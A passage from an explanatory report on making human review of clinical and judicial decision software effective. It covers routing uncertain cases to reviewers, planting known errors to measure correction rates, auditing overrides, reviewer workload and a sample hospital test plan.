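- self-control, meaning that they can choose a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom can prevent;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

On this account, someone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A reviewer who lacks one of these is therefore a poor candidate for blame, regardless of the software licence's terms.

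Cigna's doctors had the power to approve a claim. A former Cigna doctor said they didn't open the files, which would mean they lacked knowledge of the claims they were deciding. Their intentions were also under pressure because their employer saved money on each denial. More authority or a course on automation bias would not have helped, because they needed time to read the files and a reason to want the right answer.

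The Spanish police, by contrast, have full power to correct the most dangerous mistake, a risk rating that is too low, but they may not know enough to spot it if nobody has had time to question the neighbours. An overworked officer also has a motive to leave the rating alone. Sterz and colleagues call it a role conflict when the person who checks a system has other goals that depend on its output. The remedy here is more investigation and more staff.

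The conditions are less useful for confirming that a review works. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city could override the algorithm and had a file and a hearing to draw on, yet nearly 70% of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each condition is enough, so one could say the judges lacked "sufficient" knowledge only after measuring their results.

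A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), fills some of these gaps by separating three jobs that organisations tend to give to one person. In its radiology example, a radiologist corrects individual results, safety staff watch for trends across many patients, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. A clinical lead can suspend the software for the conditions it handles badly. Dividing the work this way would have helped in the heart-sound experiment, where each doctor saw too few cases to recognise the decline.

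Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, add that reviewing has to be a tolerable job. They asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

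Reviewers also need to maintain their skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the abilities a reviewer needs. They recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and having them keep practising without AI. Gan and Gan (2026) model how this loss of skill could happen even in a well-run organisation in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In their simulation, a better automated checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But staff then practise less, and when the checker first fails they catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organisation with the weaker checker. These figures are simulated, and the evidence of lost skill in colonoscopy is weak, but a hospital can check its own doctors' skills by testing them without the software.

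### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A hospital can leave some answers to the software and send the rest to a reviewer. The condition for review to improve on the system also applies to a single case. If *p* is the probability that the system is right in that case, *c* the correction rate and *w* the wrongful override rate, review helps if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pw*, or equivalently *p* < *c*/(*c* + *w*)

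A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers should see only the cases where the system is less than 89% likely to be right. Suppose the system is right in 90% of 1,000 cases overall, but knows which ones are difficult:

| Cases | System's errors | Errors the reviewer would correct | Right answers the reviewer would spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 confident (97% right) | 24 | 9.6 | 38.8 |
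| 200 uncertain (62% right) | 76 | 30.4 | 6.2 |

With no review, 100 answers are wrong. If the reviewer checks every case, 105 are wrong. If the reviewer checks only the uncertain cases, about 76 are wrong, and the reviewer does a fifth of the work.

The right cut-off depends on how harmful the errors the reviewer catches are compared with those they introduce. If each caught error is *k* times as bad as each introduced one, the rule becomes *p* < *kc*/(*kc* + *w*). At *k* = 10, the cut-off rises to 98.8%, and the reviewer should see all 1,000 cases.

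Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which the software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, that answer becomes the decision; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, limiting people to that set made the joint decisions more accurate.

Breast screening provides the best medical evidence. In the Spanish study, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations and the programme found more cancers, though it recalled more women. The nearest equivalent in criminal justice is Rambachan's estimate that a model could improve on New York judges by deciding only the kinds of case in which they made systematic mistakes. European law would make it hard to leave a significant decision entirely to software.

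Sending only low-confidence cases to human reviewers fails if the system's confidence scores don't reflect its accuracy. A faulty system could report 97% confidence while getting every case wrong, and no reviewer would see any of them. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

### Planting known errors

Natural errors may be too rare to show whether reviewers catch them. Airports solve a similar problem by inserting images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real luggage. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was planted.

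Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport, where 2.9% of bags contained a planted image. Screeners' results predicted how well they did when people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication of a screener's performance, but decisions about a person's job call for at least 0.8, which would take about 170 images by the researchers' formula.

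Inserting test cases into ordinary work has also worked in a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The most likely reason is that cancer is rare in routine screening, though the two settings also differed in other ways. A hospital that tests its doctors in a meeting room with a stack of wrong recommendations may therefore overestimate how many they would catch on the job.

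*EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI that rates teaching videos, comes closer to a reviewer's task than the study by Evans and colleagues, because it planted AI errors rather than cancers. It reports that experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If the experts had overruled the AI every time they disagreed, and had given the right answer whenever the AI was wrong, they would have improved accuracy only if the AI's own accuracy was below about 81%.

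In criminal justice, the best precedent comes from forensic laboratories. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Houston's laboratory gives its analysts mock evidence, including fingerprints and firearms, disguised as real cases. The tests are disguised because analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, as *Blind testing in firearms* explains. Police could test face recognition examiners in the same way, with searches for a person who isn't in the database. Courts can't put invented defendants in real bail hearings, but they could give judges mock files in which the risk score relies on someone else's conviction.

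Planted errors also have to look like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that some projected threats look unrealistic. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues found that planting targets in laboratory letter searches made students better at finding rare targets, but mainly those that resembled the planted ones. A hospital that plants only obvious mistakes could train its doctors to overlook subtle ones.

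### Recording and auditing overrides

A useful record contains the reviewer's first judgement, the algorithm's recommendation, the final decision and, eventually, the outcome. Experts can then re-examine a sample of cases without knowing which judgements came from the reviewer and which from the algorithm.

Suppose doctors at a hospital make 1,000 yes/no decisions, agreeing with the software 900 times and overriding it 100 times. Experts re-examine all the overrides and find that 60 corrected an error and 40 introduced one. The overrides alone show that review produced 20 more correct decisions than the software would have, because the other 900 decisions were the same as the software's.

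Re-examining only the cases where doctors disagreed with the algorithm doesn't show how many errors they missed. If experts also re-examine 100 of the 900 agreements and find five mistakes, all 900 probably contain about 45. The doctors would then have corrected 60 of 105 errors, or 57%. But five out of 100 is a rough estimate, and the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 80%. Planting known errors among the cases measures the rate more precisely for the same effort.

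The German breast screening study kept part of such a record, because its safety net logged each time a radiologist accepted or rejected an alert. Because of selective labels, auditors of court decisions must compare judges who hear similar cases, as Angelova and colleagues did.

Record-keeping can also distort the review. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must justify each override may stop overriding. Kentucky required reasons only from judges who departed from the recommendation, and judges followed it more often. A hospital that wants honest judgement should also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the algorithm.

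Management's attitude matters as much as the form. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They followed fair recommendations no more often than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests above fairness. An audit should therefore look at targets and bonuses as well as decisions.

### Protected time

Reviewers need time to read what they are checking, but most of the evidence on how much time they need comes from outside healthcare and criminal justice. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. Hua and colleagues found in the laboratory that time pressure made people rely more on a face-matching system.

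Radiologists work under different conditions from airport staff, and none of this evidence establishes the right length for a hospital shift or a bail hearing. Time alone is also not enough, since the doctors in the Lahore trial had about 12 minutes per case and still followed planted errors. A sensible approach is to time careful reviewers on a sample of cases, then set the workload accordingly. If cases the software rates with high confidence no longer need review, the same staff can spend longer on the rest. In the example above, they would have five times as long for each remaining case.

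### Monitoring many cases at once

A failing system is much easier to notice across many doctors' cases than in one doctor's. The hypothetical doctor in the heart-sound section disagreed with the system in about three of the first ten cases and four or five of the next ten, a rise that could easily be chance. But if 24 such doctors each saw different patients, the hospital would count about 72 disagreements across their first ten cases each and 108 across their next ten, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

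Tracking how often doctors disagree with the system requires them to record an answer before they see the system's. A rise in disagreements could mean that either the software or the doctors have got worse, so someone then has to test both on cases with known answers.

The MASAI researchers also monitored results across their whole programme. A court could track how often released defendants with each score miss a court date, and whether judges in different courtrooms treat the same score alike. New York's figures show that such data exist, but finding an unexplained gap between boroughs helps only if someone has the authority to act on it.

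### A test plan for one hospital

Suppose a hospital's software labels heart tracings as normal or abnormal and is right 95% of the time. Its doctors are also right 95% of the time without the software. An audit of overrides shows that, with the software, they spoil 2% of its right answers. With correction rate *c*, the doctors and software together are right in

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05*c* = 0.931 + 0.05*c*

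of cases. This exceeds 95% only if *c* is above 38%. Below that, the hospital would do better to let either the doctors or the software work alone.

The number of planted errors needed to estimate *c* within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is about

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*²

The worst case is *c* = 0.5, which gives:

| Margin of error | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 25 |
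| 10 percentage points | 97 |
| 5 percentage points | 385 |

The hospital could start with 100 old tracings that the software misread, have experts confirm the diagnoses, and add 100 that the software got right so that reviewers can't recognize inserted tracings by the software's errors. Spread over six months among 20,000 real tracings, these 200 would make up about 1% of the work. Evans and colleagues used invented names and kept their planted cases out of official reporting, and the radiologists had agreed to take part. The hospital would need the same precautions so that nobody treats an invented patient or delays a real patient's care.

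It should also decide in advance what it will do with the result:

| Planted errors corrected, out of 100 | Action |
|---|---|
| 28 or fewer | Stop using the software for this task |
| 29 to 47 | Add a second reader and plant 300 more errors |
| 48 or more | Continue, and repeat the test every year |

If the true rate were 38%, chance would produce a result as low as 28 about one time in 40, and a result as high as 48 about as often. After the additional 300, the hospital should continue only if doctors have corrected at least 172 of the 400. The system might still be useful with a lower total, but a hospital that tells patients a doctor will catch the software's mistakes should have to show that doctors do catch them.

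The result describes only the department as a whole, because with 20 doctors, each would see about five planted errors, too few to judge anyone individually. The threshold also treats all errors as equally harmful, so the hospital should set a stricter one for mistakes that could kill. If the correction rate is too low only because the doctors do worse with the software than without it, the hospital could try showing them the recommendation later, then repeat the test before bringing the software back.

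Six months is too long to wait if the software suddenly breaks, so experts should also reread 50 random tracings each week. If the software is 95% accurate, they would expect to find two or three errors, and would find eight or more only about once in six years. If accuracy fell to 80%, they would have about an 81% chance of finding at least eight in the first week. Eight errors should be enough to suspend the software that day, whether or not any doctor has complained.
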